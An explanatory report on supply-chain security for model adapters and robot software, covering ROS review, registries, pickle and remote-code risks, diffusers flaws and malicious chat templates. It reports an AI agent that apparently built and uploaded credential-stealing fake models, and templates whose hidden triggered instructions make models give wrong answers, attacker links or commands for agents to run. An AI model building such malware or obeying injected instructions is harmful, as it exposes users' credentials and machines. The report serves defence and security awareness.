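Release managers cannot make up for the lack of code review when they sync a distribution. The Humble sync on 7 August 2026 brought in 40 new packages and 747 updates, and nobody could read that much code every few weeks. Managers are concerned with whether the packages build and work together.

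The maintainers are also automating the sync for Rolling, the distribution that receives new work first. Under the plan, the sync will run automatically if a standard set of desktop packages builds successfully and at least 80% of all packages are available. As of 8 September 2026, the change was waiting for a trial on a test build farm.

Separately, the committee has raised the idea of dropping human review for routine updates from maintainers who already have permission. If it adopted both changes, an update to the gripper driver could reach Rolling users without anyone but the engineer looking at it. That would save volunteers a lot of work, and because reviewers see so little of an update now, it might weaken security less than it seems. But it would remove the last person who could notice something odd, such as a sudden release from a project that had been inactive for years.

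### Dependencies and rosdep

The gripper driver probably needs other software, such as a library for communicating over a serial port. The same library can have different names on Ubuntu, Fedora and other systems, so the engineer lists a common name, or key, in package.xml. A tool called rosdep looks up the key in a shared database and finds the right package for the user's system.

The database is in the same GitHub repository as the index, but changes to it need two people, usually one reviewer to approve the change and another to merge it. Contributors should link to the public listing of the package they want to add and explain what they need it for, so that later maintainers have a record.

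The rules also limit where the software may come from. On Ubuntu, a key must refer to a package in ROS's own repositories or in Ubuntu's Main, Universe or Multiverse collections. Debian, Fedora and other systems have similar lists. For Arch Linux, contributors may use the official repositories but may not directly add packages from the AUR, a collection that users maintain. In effect, ROS relies on the maintainers of established Linux distributions to decide what is acceptable.

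Python packages are an exception. If the operating system does not provide a Python library, a rosdep key can specify that it be installed with pip, Python's package installer. The library must then be on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyPI is more like the Hub than Ubuntu, since anyone with an account can publish there without prior approval.

ROS's sample pip entry gives the library's name but no version. Suppose two reviewers approve such an entry for a small library, and a year later someone steals the library author's PyPI password and uploads a malicious version. By default, pip installs the newest suitable version, so a developer who then runs rosdep on a new computer could get the malicious one, even though the approved entry hasn't changed.

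Customers who install the gripper driver with apt are less exposed to this. ROS requires native system packages for the binaries it distributes, so pip entries matter mainly to people who build from source, as many robot developers do.

### What the apt signature proves

When a customer installs the driver, apt first downloads a signed file called Release. It contains checksums for the repository's package lists, and those lists contain checksums for the packages. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the checksum. One signature can therefore protect thousands of packages. According to APT's documentation, the purpose is to prevent people without the signing key from modifying the packages in the archive.

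Apt checks the archive's signature but does not check a separate one on each package. According to APT's manual, trusting an archive means trusting its maintainers, and does not mean that its packages are free of malicious code. If the engineer put a harmful function in her driver and a maintainer accepted the release, the signature would still be valid, because it would prove only that the customer had received the same driver that ROS published.

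In Debian, a package maintainer signs each upload with a personal key. ROS's release guide doesn't include this step. The engineer authenticates to GitHub with a token, and customers check a signature from the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF), which manages the ROS repositories. In the forum thread *Again... Snapshot repo GPG key expired*, a member of the infrastructure team says the signing keys are in many ways the most important assets OSRF manages.

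The signature does protect packages from tampering during download. This matters because the main ROS package server did not offer encrypted connections in 2025, according to the infrastructure team's reply beneath the Infrastructure PMC's *ROS signing key migration guide*. New users still have to get their first copy of the key from a trustworthy source, and the team was moving that download to GitHub. The team also put the key in an ordinary package so that replacements can arrive with other updates. Before that, almost any key change required manual work on every computer that used the repositories, which had made the team reluctant to change the key.

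No signature helps if an intruder controls the machines that produce the packages, and intruders did compromise the build farm in 2019.

### The Hub and ROS compared

The Hub automatically scans for malicious code, which ROS's reviewers are not asked to look for. But in ROS, people review packages at stages where the Hub has no human review.

| | Hugging Face Hub | ROS packages installed with apt |
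|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Nobody, before publication | An index maintainer accepts each release; a release manager starts the sync |
| What is checked | Malware, suspicious imports and leaked secrets, by automatic scans after upload | Licence, name and package structure, by people; whether the package compiles, by the build farm |
| Who builds | The publisher | The build farm, from public source, though some packages download ready-made binaries |
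| Who signs | The publisher, if they choose to | OSRF, for the whole archive |
| How fast an update reaches users | At once, unless the user has fixed the version | Usually two days to a month; sometimes more than ten weeks |

The delay helps when an update is malicious, because people who use the testing repository may notice the problem before the next sync. A bad file on the Hub is available to everyone immediately. But the delay also holds back repairs. If the engineer had fixed a dangerous fault in her driver on 19 June 2026, Jazzy users who relied on apt would still have been waiting for the new version on 1 September, unless the release manager had arranged an extra sync.

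ROS's approach would be difficult to copy on the Hub. The index had about 11 open pull requests on 1 September and about 35 a week later, whereas the Hub was receiving thousands of new models a day in 2025. Hugging Face would also have to repeat the training of each weight adapter to rebuild it the way the build farm rebuilds a driver.

### Ways around the review

Users can get ROS software that has had none of these checks. If a package needs a newer version of a system library that might disrupt other software, the ROS project suggests distributing the package separately, as source code or through a personal package archive (PPA) for Ubuntu.

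Building from source is the simplest route. A developer downloads the gripper driver from the company's page and compiles it, perhaps months before any reviewer sees it. The developer can read the code first but has no OSRF signature to confirm that it is the version ROS published. Attackers could also offer a modified copy of a well-known package, and researchers have built a trojaned ROS 2 security package in the laboratory.

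A third-party apt repository feels more official because the customer uses the same command as before. Its owner decides what goes in and signs it with their own key, so the signature proves only that the packages came from that owner. Adding a repository is a bigger decision than installing a single package because, by default, apt generally chooses the highest version available from any of the user's repositories. A repository added for the gripper driver could therefore also replace unrelated packages. Installation scripts run with full control of the computer.

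Robot makers have good reasons to run their own repositories. The ROS documentation gives the example of a manufacturer that wants full control over how it releases firmware and drivers, and ROS provides its packaging tools for this. In August 2026 one maintainer was working on a way for anyone to run similar builds through GitHub, partly so that groups could produce their own small distributions. A manufacturer may test its drivers far more thoroughly than the ROS reviewers would, but customers have to trust that it does.

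Even a package that went through every step can download unreviewed material later. The llama_ros packages, for example, download language models and LoRA adapters from the Hub when the user launches the packages. A ROS reviewer would be approving the code that downloads an adapter but not the adapter itself, which its publisher could replace after the review.

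## How do gated, private and company-run registries differ?

Most restrictions on a registry have little to do with the quality of its files. A gated repository on the Hub limits who can download an adapter, and a company's own registry also limits who can publish one. Neither arrangement requires anyone to examine the adapter.

### Gated repositories

Suppose the lawyer with the contract-summary adapter wants to know who uses it. She can turn on access requests in the repository's settings, which makes it a gated repository, as Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains. Anyone who wants the files must then log in, open the page in a browser and agree to share their username and email address with her. By default, the Hub grants the request at once, but she can approve each request herself instead. She can also ask for more information, such as the person's employer, and block anyone later without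 notice.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hub's models, notes that users often get access to gated models just by sharing a username and email address. Meta is stricter with its Llama models and reviews each applicant's information, which can take a few days, according to its *Hugging Face* page.

These checks all apply to the person downloading. Hugging Face's *Organizations* page suggests access requests for organisations that need to track users for licensing or privacy reasons. The Hub scans every file whether or not its repository is gated, so a gate adds no check on the adapter. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* says that paying organisations can group their repositories behind one request, and that approval opens all of them, "including future ones".

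An attacker could gate a malicious adapter too. Gating might make the adapter look more official, and it would give the attacker the email addresses of people about to run it. It could also slow down the outside researchers who find many of the Hub's malicious models, because their software would need permission to download the files.

Gating does help after something goes wrong. The lawyer can download a list of everyone who requested access, with their email addresses, and warn them about a fault. With an open repository, she would not know whom to contact.

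Users can often get around a gate. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone waiting for access to Llama models learned that other accounts had uploaded ungated copies. A user who downloads one of those copies gets the files from a publisher other than the one they meant to trust.

### Private repositories and company registries

In a private repository, an organisation also limits publishing to its members, rather than allowing anyone with an account to publish. Every member can contribute to the organisation's repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, though administrators can set narrower roles. But a member may have downloaded the adapter from a stranger, so its presence in a private repository doesn't show who made it.

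A company can also control what its staff take from the public Hub. Hugging Face's *Network Security* describes a policy for people connecting from the company's network, available on Hugging Face's most expensive business plan. Administrators can block a type of repository, an organisation or a single repository, and list exceptions. A bank could block all models except a dozen approved ones. But the rules apply to repositories rather than particular versions, so they would not have stopped the publishers who changed their models' chat templates after gaining users.

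An internal registry with its own copies closes that gap. Red Hat recommends keeping approved adapters in a private registry and identifying each by its SHA-256 digest, a type of checksum. The company's servers should never fetch an adapter from the public Hub when they start. Red Hat also advises testing each adapter before it goes into production, including with confidential-looking text and with requests that should not make the model use any tools. (Red Hat sells software for all this, but the advice does not depend on its products.)

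The operator of an internal registry decides how much it checks. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, publishes a model registry called Bailo that can scan uploads with ClamAV and ModelScan, which look for malicious code, as the Hub's scanners do. The company version of JFrog's scanner also looks for code that runs when a model is loaded. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists pickle, PyTorch and several other formats as covered, but not safetensors, the usual format for LoRA adapters.

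### Registries for image and language models

Civitai is a popular site where users share image models and LoRA adapters. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single LoRA there can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents a service that runs ClamAV on model files. *LoRAShield* (2025) argues that Civitai favours a wide choice of models over rigorous vetting. Lyu and colleagues, who built a backdoored image adapter in the laboratory, say that the main model-sharing sites generally don't check LoRAs for backdoors.

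Civitai's creators can publish several versions of a model, each with its own files and description. The company can also remove models on a very large scale. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai announced a ban on models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. It then deleted at least 50,000 of these models. The company acted because people used such models to make sexual images without consent, not because of malicious code.

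ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to the Hub, also lets any user upload. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found no documentation that the platform scanned uploads as of October 2025. ModelScope warned users about models that run their own Python code, but only after they had downloaded them. It may scan uploads without documenting it, but users have no reason to assume so.

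Arc en Ciel, a smaller German site for image models, accepts uploads from registered users but allows normal downloads only of files that its checks have marked as clean. It holds back pickle files even when they pass a ClamAV scan and load safely in a restricted test. If a listing points to a file on another site, the download stays blocked until Arc en Ciel has verified its own copy. These checks come closer to vetting than a gate does, and they don't require limiting who can join. They cover malware and file structure, so a well-formed adapter with a backdoor could still pass.

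### Registries for robots

The ROS Central Registry, from the robotics software company Intrinsic, repackages ROS software for users of the build tool Bazel. The engineer's gripper driver could appear there without her doing anything, because the registry starts from the releases in rosdistro. Intrinsic's *Developer guide* describes a program that records the location of each package's source code and a checksum. Maintainers then fix whatever fails to build or pass its tests, so the registry lags behind the official releases.

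Contributors propose fixes through pull requests, which may contain only a new version of a package and the updated release that uses it. A patched package gets its own version number so that users can tell it differs from the original. For example, the version number of a patched copy of the core library rclcpp 30.1.4-1 ends in "rcr.1". The checksum protects against someone replacing the source code later, but not against an official release that was already malicious, because the program would record a correct checksum for the malicious code. The guide explains how to add and patch releases but not how to withdraw one, and its example keeps the old release beside the new.

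Viam makes software for running and updating robots remotely, and its registry holds software modules and machine-learning models. An organisation can keep a module private, make it public, or leave it unlisted for people who know its name. According to Viam's *Deploy a Module*, the upload tool checks that the archive contains the program that starts the module, that the computer is allowed to run that program, and that no link in the archive points outside it. The publisher can skip all three checks. The checks catch packaging mistakes, but a harmful module could easily pass them.

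By default, Viam robots install a new version within a few minutes of its release, while ROS updates take days or weeks to arrive. Someone who stole a publisher's key could therefore send a malicious version to a whole fleet before anyone noticed, though a fix would arrive just as quickly. A robot's owner can avoid unexpected updates by pinning the version, but the robot then misses fixes until someone changes the setting.

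Removing a module is harder. Viam's *Update and manage modules you created* states that publishers cannot delete a module, or a single version of it, while any machine is using it. This prevents a publisher from suddenly disabling other people's robots. Publishers can instead mark a module as deprecated, which hides it from other organisations' searches and stops people from adding it to new machines. Existing machines continue to run it, with a warning on their settings page. Viam's staff may be able to intervene, but a publisher who discovers a dangerous fault has to release a new version and contact anyone still using the old one.

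The Chinese robot maker Unitree launched an app store for its G1 humanoid in December 2025 and formally opened it as UniStore in May 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026). EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025) reports that users can upload trained models for dances, martial arts or work movements, which others can install with one click. These are whole motion models rather than adapters.

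Developers can release new versions of what they upload to Unitree's store, according to *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*, a page by the reseller RoboStore. Running a downloaded action is meant to feel the same as running one that came with the robot. TechRadar's *Now there's a robot app store* noted that it was unclear whether Unitree would vet uploads as Apple does for its App Store. Owners therefore have reason to ask whether a manufacturer has tested what its store offers, rather than assume that it has.

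### Copies that survive removal

Deleting an adapter from one registry often leaves copies elsewhere. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight sites. All the models were advertised for uses that the major sites prohibit or restrict. The total includes LoRA adapters and whole models, with each version and copy counted separately. Nearly 41% carried labels showing that the site had copied them from another.

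CivArchive, a site that preserves access to deleted models, had 8,318 of the listings. Civitai had removed 997 of those, or 12%, but people could still get them through CivArchive. A malicious adapter could remain available in the same way, but these figures don't measure how often that happens, because Civitai removed these listings under content rules and about three quarters of the whole collection involved sexual material.

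CivArchive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, especially on the Hub. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files to 942 Hub repositories belonging to 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had an empty model card or none. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users began organising on Discord to copy models to the Hub earlier in May 2025, when Civitai signalled policy changes, and stepped up the effort once the company announced the ban. They gave the copies names like "LORA" and "Test model", so a moderator searching the Hub for a celebrity's name would not find them. People could look up the files on a separate site by their old name or SHA-256 checksum.

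If registries shared lists of the files they had removed, they could use the same checksums to recognise those files elsewhere. This would catch exact copies but not repackaged ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored language model an average of 2.4 times. The copies were in compressed formats and spread across separate accounts and registries, mainly the Hub and Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer. These were whole models rather than adapters, but they show that taking down the original may achieve little. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nude images on the forum 4chan, concludes that sites should put more effort into screening models before publication than into deleting them afterwards.

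Malware has survived in copies of PyPI, the Python package index. *IntelliRadar* (2024) found over 1,000 malicious packages in PyPI's mirrors, which receive no notice when PyPI removes a package. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that some mirroring software also fails to copy deletions. These were ordinary software packages, but a company that mirrors adapters would have the same problem unless it checked for removals.

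An internal mirror can help or harm, depending on when it copies a file. Suppose a law firm copies the contract adapter on Monday. If a thief replaces the public file on Tuesday, the firm still has the good version. But if the thief replaced it on Sunday and the lawyer restores the original on Wednesday, public users get the good version back while the firm keeps running the bad one. The firm's digest check still passes because the digest it recorded was that of the bad file.

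Copies of gated files can likewise remain after a publisher withdraws access. The cloud company Exoscale uses a customer's Hub token to import a gated model, then runs the model from its own stored copy, according to the company's *Deploy gated model*. If the publisher later blocks that customer on the Hub, that does not by itself delete the copy.

### Does restriction mean better vetting?

A well-run company registry has fewer publishers than a public one, and the company knows who they are. If an adapter turns out to be dangerous, an administrator can withdraw it and find the systems that use it without waiting for a public host to act. These advantages depend on good records and matter most after somebody has discovered the problem.

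There is little evidence that restricted registries contain safer files. OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision software, is one of the stricter public registries because its maintainers review every contribution. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* reports that Bandit, a program that flags risky patterns in Python code, flagged 12 of OpenMMLab's 16 repositories (75%), compared with 7.7% of the Hub repositories that contained their own loading code.

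These results don't show that review makes code worse. About 86% of the warnings for OpenMMLab concerned weak error handling, mostly a common and usually harmless way of writing checks, and sixteen repositories is a tiny sample. Bandit is also designed to find careless code rather than malicious code. A better test would be to upload the same harmless imitation of a malicious adapter to open and restricted registries, with their operators' permission, and record how many registries detected it before anyone could download it.

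## How can loading an adapter run a stranger's code?

A LoRA weights file holds only matrices, but software that loads an adapter often reads more than the weights. It may download a base model, import Python files or run a small program that formats conversations, and each of these steps can let a stranger's code run. Almost all the known cases involve whole models or impostor repositories. They matter for adapters because an adapter cannot run without a base model and much of the same software loads both.

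### Pickle weights

Malicious code in a pickle file can run while PyTorch loads the weights. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch model files found on the Hub that, when loaded, downloaded remote access trojans, which let an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. The two nullifAI models, which also carried malicious code in pickle files, seem to have gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

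PyTorch's loading function now has a setting called weights_only, which blocks instructions that go beyond rebuilding the weights. ThreatRoundup recommends version 2.6 or later, where the setting is on by default. A program can still turn it off.

Storing the weights in safetensors format completely blocks this way of running code, but has no effect on the others, which start in other files such as Python scripts, templates and configurations.

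### Remote code

Some models have a structure that Hugging Face's libraries do not include. The publisher can supply the missing Python files in the repository and specify in the configuration which ones the loader should import. When someone loads the model, this remote code runs on their computer and can read files, open network connections and do anything else that the user's account permits.

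The safeguard is a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. If a repository needs its own code and the setting is off, the loader stops with an error message that links to the file so the user can read it first. But the message also gives the setting that removes the error, and an impatient user can copy it without opening the link. Once the setting is on, the library runs the code without checking what it does.

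A typical LoRA adapter needs no code of its own, because the library already contains the code for applying its matrices. An adapter whose model card lists trust_remote_code as a requirement is therefore worth inspecting, although the setting may be needed only for its base model.

### An AI agent that published malware

In November 2026, one account published two fake models five hours apart. JFrog reported that they came from an AI agent and were meant to steal credentials. The first was disguised as a tuned version of Llama 3.2 and, according to ThreatRoundup, used three routes at once to try to run malicious code. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and its chat template tried to break out of the software that processes templates.

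Each route had a safeguard. Leaving trust_remote_code off blocked the Python files, and PyTorch's default setting blocked the pickles. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, blocked the third route by processing templates in a restricted environment, but some servers process them without one.

The malicious code collected the computer's environment variables and any access token for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on the Hub. A firewall that lets a server download models from Hugging Face might well allow the upload too. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads from servers that only need to download, which would have prevented the theft, although the code would still have run.

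JFrog concluded with high confidence that an agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent revealed itself fourteen seconds after the upload, when its own test run triggered the malicious code, which posted the agent's API key, database password and task list to the Hub. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

The Hub gave no warning about the second model, which had no weights for a pickle scanner to examine. Its Python files would still have stolen credentials from anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code on. The code searched for stored models and the settings of particular databases, so the agent was probably targeting a specific model-serving platform. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

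### When the trust check misses the code

A user who leaves trust_remote_code off relies on the library to enforce that setting. Hugging Face's diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio, failed to do so for a time. It is downloaded about seven million times a month. In July 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described several flaws in diffusers that let a malicious repository run code without the user's consent.

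Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. In the first, it read the configuration, checked whether loading would run the repository's own code, and stopped if the user had not allowed that. In the second, it read the downloaded files again and imported any custom code it found. The second stage did not repeat the check, so it would run any code the first check missed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

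Zaban and Shani, who work at the security company Zafran, found two ways to exploit the gap:

- The two stages used different rules for recognising custom code. A file with a particular name passed the check, and the loader then imported it. The model could still work normally, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything. (This is CVE-2026-44827, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10.)
- Diffusers fetched the configuration first and the rest of the repository in a separate request, and each request took the newest version. An attacker could change the repository in between, after the check had passed. (This is CVE-2026-45804, with a severity of 7.5.)

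The gap between the requests was only about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker was unlikely to catch a chosen victim. But the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly insert and remove the malicious version until a switch fell in the gap during someone's download. If a repository got 10,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, each switch would catch 10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 = 0.035 downloads on average, or about one victim every 29 switches. Users who already had all the files on disk were safe from this attack.

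A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more variants, all tracked as CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and its custom code from another, but diffusers looked for the code only in the model repository's list of files. The other two affected models already on the user's disk, where the check did not run. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, a public vulnerability record, confirms that the code ran even if the user had explicitly set trust_remote_code to false.

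All these flaws affect versions of diffusers before 0.38.0, which moved the check to the point where the library imports the code. Zafran reported its two flaws on 19 March 2026 and Hugging Face released the new version on 30 April, so users could update almost three months before Zafran published its full account. Zaban and Shani report no attacks that used the flaws.

They also found a related flaw in transformers, which affects people who have already agreed to run a repository's code. In some cases the library reads the configuration from one version of the repository and fetches the code from a newer one. A user could approve harmless code after reading it, but run different code. The library prints a warning about the new files but runs them anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, and users can protect themselves by specifying the exact version to download.

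In June 2026, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) also reported a flaw that could let malicious models run code. Keeping the loading software up to date is therefore as important as leaving trust_remote_code off.

### Scripts that the user runs

Some model cards tell users to download the repository and run a setup script. The script runs outside the loading library, so neither trust_remote_code nor PyTorch's safeguard applies. The user has to rely on antivirus software and on reading the script. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a repository impersonating OpenAI used this method in 2026 to install password-stealing malware.

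Reading the script may not reveal what it will do, because it can fetch instructions from another site when it runs. The attacker can then change those instructions without touching the repository. In the fake game-cheat campaign of November 2026, which used Hub pages rather than adapters, the attackers didn't need a script in the repository. According to TechRadar, they led visitors to an outside website with instructions to paste a command into Windows.

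Genuine software projects often include set-up scripts, so a request to run one doesn't show that an adapter is malicious. But a LoRA adapter in the standard format should load with a few lines of code, so its publisher would need a good reason to ask users to run a script as well.

### Chat templates

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long text. The chat template arranges that text and marks which parts come from the user, the model and the system instructions, which set the model's general behaviour. Templates are small programs written in Jinja, a language for filling in text, and they can contain conditions such as "if the message includes this word, add that sentence". GGUF, a popular format for running models on a personal computer, stores the template in the model file.

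A template can run code if the software that processes it gives it access to Python's functions. JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF model ran code this way. It affected versions of llama-cpp-python, a library for running such models, before 0.2.72. Processing templates in a restricted environment prevents this.

A template can also do harm without running any code, by adding hidden instructions to the conversation. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this by Pillar Security and Fujitsu on 18 open models. The researchers altered the templates so that certain phrases in a user's message would trigger hidden instructions, then sent the models about 72,000 queries.

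In one test, hidden instructions to give plausible wrong answers cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. In another, the models gave out web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 90% of the time. When the trigger phrases were absent, the models showed no measured change in behaviour. The results varied by less than 5% across four programs for running models, so the attack does not depend on a bug in any one of them. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be easier to manipulate, presumably because they also followed the hidden instructions better.

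The altered files passed every scan on the Hub. Pillar Security (2025) reported the technique to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. Both indicated that they did not consider it a vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet the models. Their position is narrowly defensible because the software is working as designed, but few users know that a template exists. Pillar also found that an attacker could make the Hub's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one.

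Anyone who reads the right file can spot a malicious template, which is a big advantage over a backdoor in the weights. Fogel recommends comparing it with the original model's template. By Fogel's count, the Hub had more than 180,000 compressed models in January 2026, and only about 2,600 of them had distinct templates. A registry could therefore review the unusual ones by hand. (Pillar sells tools for finding such templates, but it also offers a free scanner.)

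The test covered only GGUF files, but switching to safetensors does not remove the risk. 黃 explains that safetensors models keep the template in a separate file, which an attacker can alter just as easily. An adapter's repository could carry such a file too, though this is an inference from how templates work, since the documented cases involve whole models.

### The Malspark scan

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malspark's scan of 26 November 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found the five models with altered chat templates.

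Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which advertised them as "uncensored". Each model file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program hidden after the last matrix. Software for running GGUF models stops reading at that point, so the program did nothing by itself. The command that the altered templates put at the start of every reply would unpack and start the program.

Once a user ran the command, the program could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The safeguard here is the user's caution about commands that a model suggests.

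The other three, from a second account, were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Their templates added a fake system instruction whenever a message contained a trigger phrase, such as "What is". An AI agent with permission to run commands could have followed that instruction without anyone pasting anything. Malspark could not recover the script the agent was meant to download. 黃 advises users to turn off any setting that lets an agent run commands without confirmation.

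Five in 3.27 million isn't the rate of malicious models on the Hub. Malspark's published scanner, gguf-radar, checks for extra data after the weights and for suspicious templates. If the full scan used the same checks, it would have missed malicious Python and pickle files and backdoors in the weights. Only 226,310 of the repositories, about 7%, contained GGUF models. Ali and Case found 146 malicious models among about 329,000 uploads in two rounds of scanning earlier in 2026.

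The scan also covered one host on one day. Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX agent's repositories two days earlier, so they could not appear in the results. After Hugging Face disabled one of the fake Qwen3 models, a copy with the malicious template was still available from Ollama.

*Canary*, an earlier audit, reports 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 GGUF models, which is more than Malspark's scan found among a larger number of models. The two projects may have defined "malicious" differently, or Hugging Face may have removed some of the 24 before Malspark's scan.

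### An adapter that names a malicious base model

Suppose someone at a law firm finds an adapter for summarising contracts. Its repository contains a safetensors file and a short configuration, and has passed all the Hub's scans. But the configuration names a base model in a repository that an attacker controls. The loader would fetch that repository, including any pickle weights, remote code or malicious template in it.

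This route is inferred from how the loading software works, not from a documented attack. The closest documented parallel is the diffusers variant in which the trust check examined one repository but the code came from another.

The safeguards for pickle files and remote code should still apply to the base model. They would help less if the law firm had already turned on trust_remote_code because its usual base model needs it, since that permission could also cover the attacker's model. The safeguards also depend on the loader. The model loader in Unsloth, a tool often used to train LoRA adapters, executed code with trust disabled, according to the title of a report Fogel published in October 2026.

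The firm can avoid the problem by choosing the base model itself. It would load a known version of, say, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the official repository and then attach the adapter. An adapter trained for a different model might fail to load or give poor answers, but the firm would no longer download whatever base model the adapter's configuration names. An organisation that runs many adapters could also check the base model named in each configuration against an approved list before loading anything.

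### Environments and plugins for robots

Hugging Face's LeRobot library can load simulation environments from the Hub. These are virtual worlds in which users can train or test a policy before it controls a real robot. Hugging Face's *Loading Environments from the Hub* explains that anyone can publish an environment and that each must contain a Python file, normally called env.py. When a user loads an environment, LeRobot downloads and runs this file.

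Loading an environment this way always runs the publisher's code, so LeRobot always requires trust_remote_code. Hugging Face advises users to read env.py first and to pin the exact commit, so that the publisher cannot later change the code they run. An environment may also list Python packages it needs, which users have to install themselves. Hugging Face recommends checking that list for anything suspicious. Someone who reads only env.py could miss malicious code in one of the packages.

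LeRobot users can also add new kinds of policy as plugins, which are separate Python packages. Hugging Face's *Adding a Policy* says a plugin is usually the right starting point, because developers can publish it on PyPI without submitting anything to LeRobot's maintainers. To add a policy to LeRobot itself, a developer has to submit a pull request with tests and go through review.

After a user installs a plugin with pip, LeRobot's training and evaluation tools can use it automatically. The documented steps do not include trust_remote_code, so installing the package is the only step where the user agrees to run its code. The policy's weights may come separately from the Hub as a safetensors file, and scanning that file would reveal nothing about the plugin. A plugin for a robot arm or camera would carry the same risk if installed the same way.

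Hugging Face suggests running untrusted environments in a container or a virtual machine, which limits what their code can reach. This isolation works well for a simulation, which needs little from the rest of the computer. It protects less when a plugin controls a real robot arm, because the plugin must be able to send commands to the motors.

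## Can names, download counts and signatures be relied on?

People choosing an adapter can rarely inspect it properly, so they check who published it, how many people have downloaded it and, for software, whether its signature is valid. Attackers have imitated well-known names and apparently faked popularity, and a signature offers little assurance if an intruder can reach the signing key. The known incidents involve whole models, impostor repositories and ROS packages, but people judge weight adapters by many of the same signals.

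### A fake at the top of the trending list

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News gives the model's Hub name as openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository that was not OpenAI's.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a model card copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including a link to OpenAI's PDF about the model. The copy differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script.

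The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then called a function that was named as if it verified the files' checksums but fetched a command from another website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

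In under 18 hours, the repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads, or nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer thought the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated", and the likes are the best evidence for this. All but 10 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fitted one of two patterns. Of these, 504 combined a first name, a surname and digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits.

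Nobody has published a similar breakdown of the downloads, so the number of real downloads is unknown. The number of victims is smaller than that, because a user also had to run the script on Windows. But even fake downloads can do harm if they push a repository up a list that people use to find models.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. These were named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and their loader fetched its command from the same web address, so the operation had been running for almost two weeks before HiddenLayer noticed the fake Privacy Filter. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran its files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it.

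Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hub accounts that imitate known organisations by using similar or identical names, a practice that was already common on registries for ordinary software.

### Downloads and victims

In October 2026, another set of fakes had far fewer downloads but left clearer evidence of victims. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hub accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of the model Qwen2 and had more than 32,000 downloads in total.

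One repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 of those downloads by 28 October, although it contained no model. It held a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The code ran only if the user had turned on trust_remote_code, and the Hub's automatic checks did not detect it.

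Pluto's researchers warn that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. The attacker's income is better evidence that some people ran the code. Pluto estimates that the main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had intervened.

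Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular one, but a copy was still available under another account.

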